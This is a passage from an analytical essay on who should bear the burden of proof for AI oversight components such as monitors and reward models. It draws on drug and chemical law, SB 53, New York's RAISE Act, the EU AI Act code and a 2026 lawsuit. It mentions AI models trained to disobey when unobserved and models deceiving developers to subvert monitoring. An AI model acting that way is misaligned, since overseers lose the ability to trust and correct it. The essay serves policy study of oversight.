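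Reward models are in one respect easier to withdraw than monitors. Training usually pauses when a developer stops using a doubtful reward model, and a delayed product is seldom a disaster. A pause can therefore pass the consistency test that switching off a monitor fails. If the developer would instead continue training with an older reward model, it has to compare the two models.

### How drug and chemical laws place the burden

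The United States has tried two default rules for new drugs. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer had to submit evidence of safety but could start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Congress reversed the default in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in other countries. Since then, manufacturers have had to wait for the FDA's approval, which requires evidence that the drug is safe and well-controlled studies showing that it works.

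The FDA approves cancer drugs with severe side effects because the disease is worse. This is the same comparison of benefits and losses as in the break-even formula. The manufacturer has the burden of proof, but the standard it must meet depends on what the drug is for.

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and also puts most of the burden on companies. Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it, with data on its hazards, before selling it. Larger quantities require more data. Certain very dangerous substances also need an authorisation, for which a company must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict other substances, however, the authorities must demonstrate an unacceptable risk. Inspectors have found many registrations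 with missing data, so assigning the burden to companies isn't enough unless somebody checks what they submit.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated chemicals much more leniently. It let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market, and the EPA could restrict one only by showing that it posed an unreasonable risk. Before the agency could make companies test a chemical, it generally had to find that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. A lack of evidence of harm could therefore keep a chemical on sale and also keep it from being tested. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days beforehand, and could go ahead if the agency did nothing.

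Even strong evidence of harm was sometimes not enough to sustain a ban. In 1989, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. A federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency hadn't properly considered the dangers of the substitutes, many of which could also cause cancer. Sunstein argues that precautionary rules ignore this kind of trade-off. But the court was applying a law that required the agency to find the least burdensome adequate remedy, so a well-documented hazard stayed legal.

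Congress amended the 1976 chemicals law in 2016. The EPA must now make a finding about each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it, and it can order tests more easily. For chemicals already in use, the agency must still find an unreasonable risk before restricting them, though it no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. An AI law that demanded evidence only for new oversight components would repeat the weakness of the 1976 law, since monitors already in use could remain in use untested.

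### From affirmative safety to current AI laws

In 2024, *Affirmative safety* proposed risk thresholds for AI that drew partly on the example of nuclear power. American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The paper's illustrative limits included 1 in 100,000 each for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and a widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

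Developers could offer evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about their own security and emergency plans. One suggested test would give a developer several models that behave identically, some of them trained to disobey when nobody was paying attention. The developer would have to identify these by examining the models' internals. According to the proposal, the most common research on model internals hadn't yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

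The numerical limits were the weakest part of the proposal. The table gave no time period for them, although a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is very different from the same risk over a model's lifetime. By the break-even formula, a limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense if the loss is about 100,000 times the benefit. Supporting that limit by direct testing would take 300,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can run trials of a catastrophe. Reactor engineers instead calculate risk by combining the failure rates of well-understood parts, such as pumps and valves. AI developers had no comparable way to calculate the risk from a model, so they could not have produced the number the proposal required.

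The AI laws that followed contain no such limits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. As enacted, its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models are the most computationally demanding. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

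These are mostly duties to disclose. A developer must describe how it decides whether a model is safe enough and must not make false statements about the risk, but it doesn't have to persuade the state that the model is safe. It must also follow its own framework, which goes beyond disclosure, although the developer chooses what the framework requires.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight mechanisms. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer can report the deception only if it notices it, so an absence of reports to the state is limited as evidence in the same way as any other clean record.

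New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would still have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and will require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

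The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to set criteria for acceptable risk, and to proceed with a model only if it judges that the model meets them. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this judgement and describes conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models since August 2026.

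Of the three, only the European code calls for a developer to show that a model is safe enough. The developer writes the criteria and makes the first judgement, but an outside authority can examine the reasoning and demand more. None of the three requires proof that a particular monitor or reward model works, although a developer would struggle to justify releasing a model under the code if the model's safety depended on an untested monitor.

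### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They argue that the companies broke a California law against unfair competition by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of computers and other property. The complaint also calls the development of artificial general intelligence an unlawful practice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The day after the filing, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

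The suit seeks the result that the strongest form of the precautionary principle would recommend, but the plaintiffs still bear the burden of proof, as in other civil cases. They can't win just because the companies haven't shown that their models are safe. They rely partly on recorded cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, so this isn't a case with no observed failures.

They also rely on the companies' own warnings about the dangers of AI. Swenson recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. That estimate makes it hard for a company to argue that the danger is imaginary. It is much weaker evidence that any particular model or safeguard is defective, because Amodei was estimating the outcome of AI as a whole.

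### The case against a heavy burden

Requiring proof before a monitor is switched on can allow harm that the monitor would have prevented. Suppose a company has no monitor and can't switch one on until the monitor has caught 3,000 harmful actions without a miss in a silent trial, where it flags actions but doesn't block them. If 300 of every million actions are harmful, the trial takes 10 million actions, and all 3,000 harmful ones go ahead. A monitor that missed 10 percent of them would fail the trial, yet it could have stopped 2,700. This is another reason to require proof when a company relies on a monitor rather than when it switches one on.

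A strict rule can also help careless developers if it doesn't bind them. Suppose a careful developer has 80 percent of the market and its agents cause harm in 1 percent of jobs, while a careless rival has the other 20 percent and a harm rate of 5 percent, for an average of 1.8 percent. If a rule halves the careful developer's harm rate but delays its products so much that the rival ends up with half the market, the average rises to 2.75 percent. If the rule also binds the rival and lowers both developers' harm rates to 0.5 percent, the average falls to the same level. An order against the five companies in the California lawsuit would bind only them, so other developers could carry on.

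Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. They were writing about society as a whole, but the idea also applies to a single component. Suppose good backups reduce the harm from a wrong database change from 1,000 times the benefit of a correct one to 100 times. The acceptable failure rate then rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, and the company needs about 300 clean trials instead of 3,000. Buying backups may be much cheaper than running the other 2,700 trials. Backups don't help if an agent publishes customers' medical files, because nobody can make them private again. For failures like that, the company would still need the longer record.
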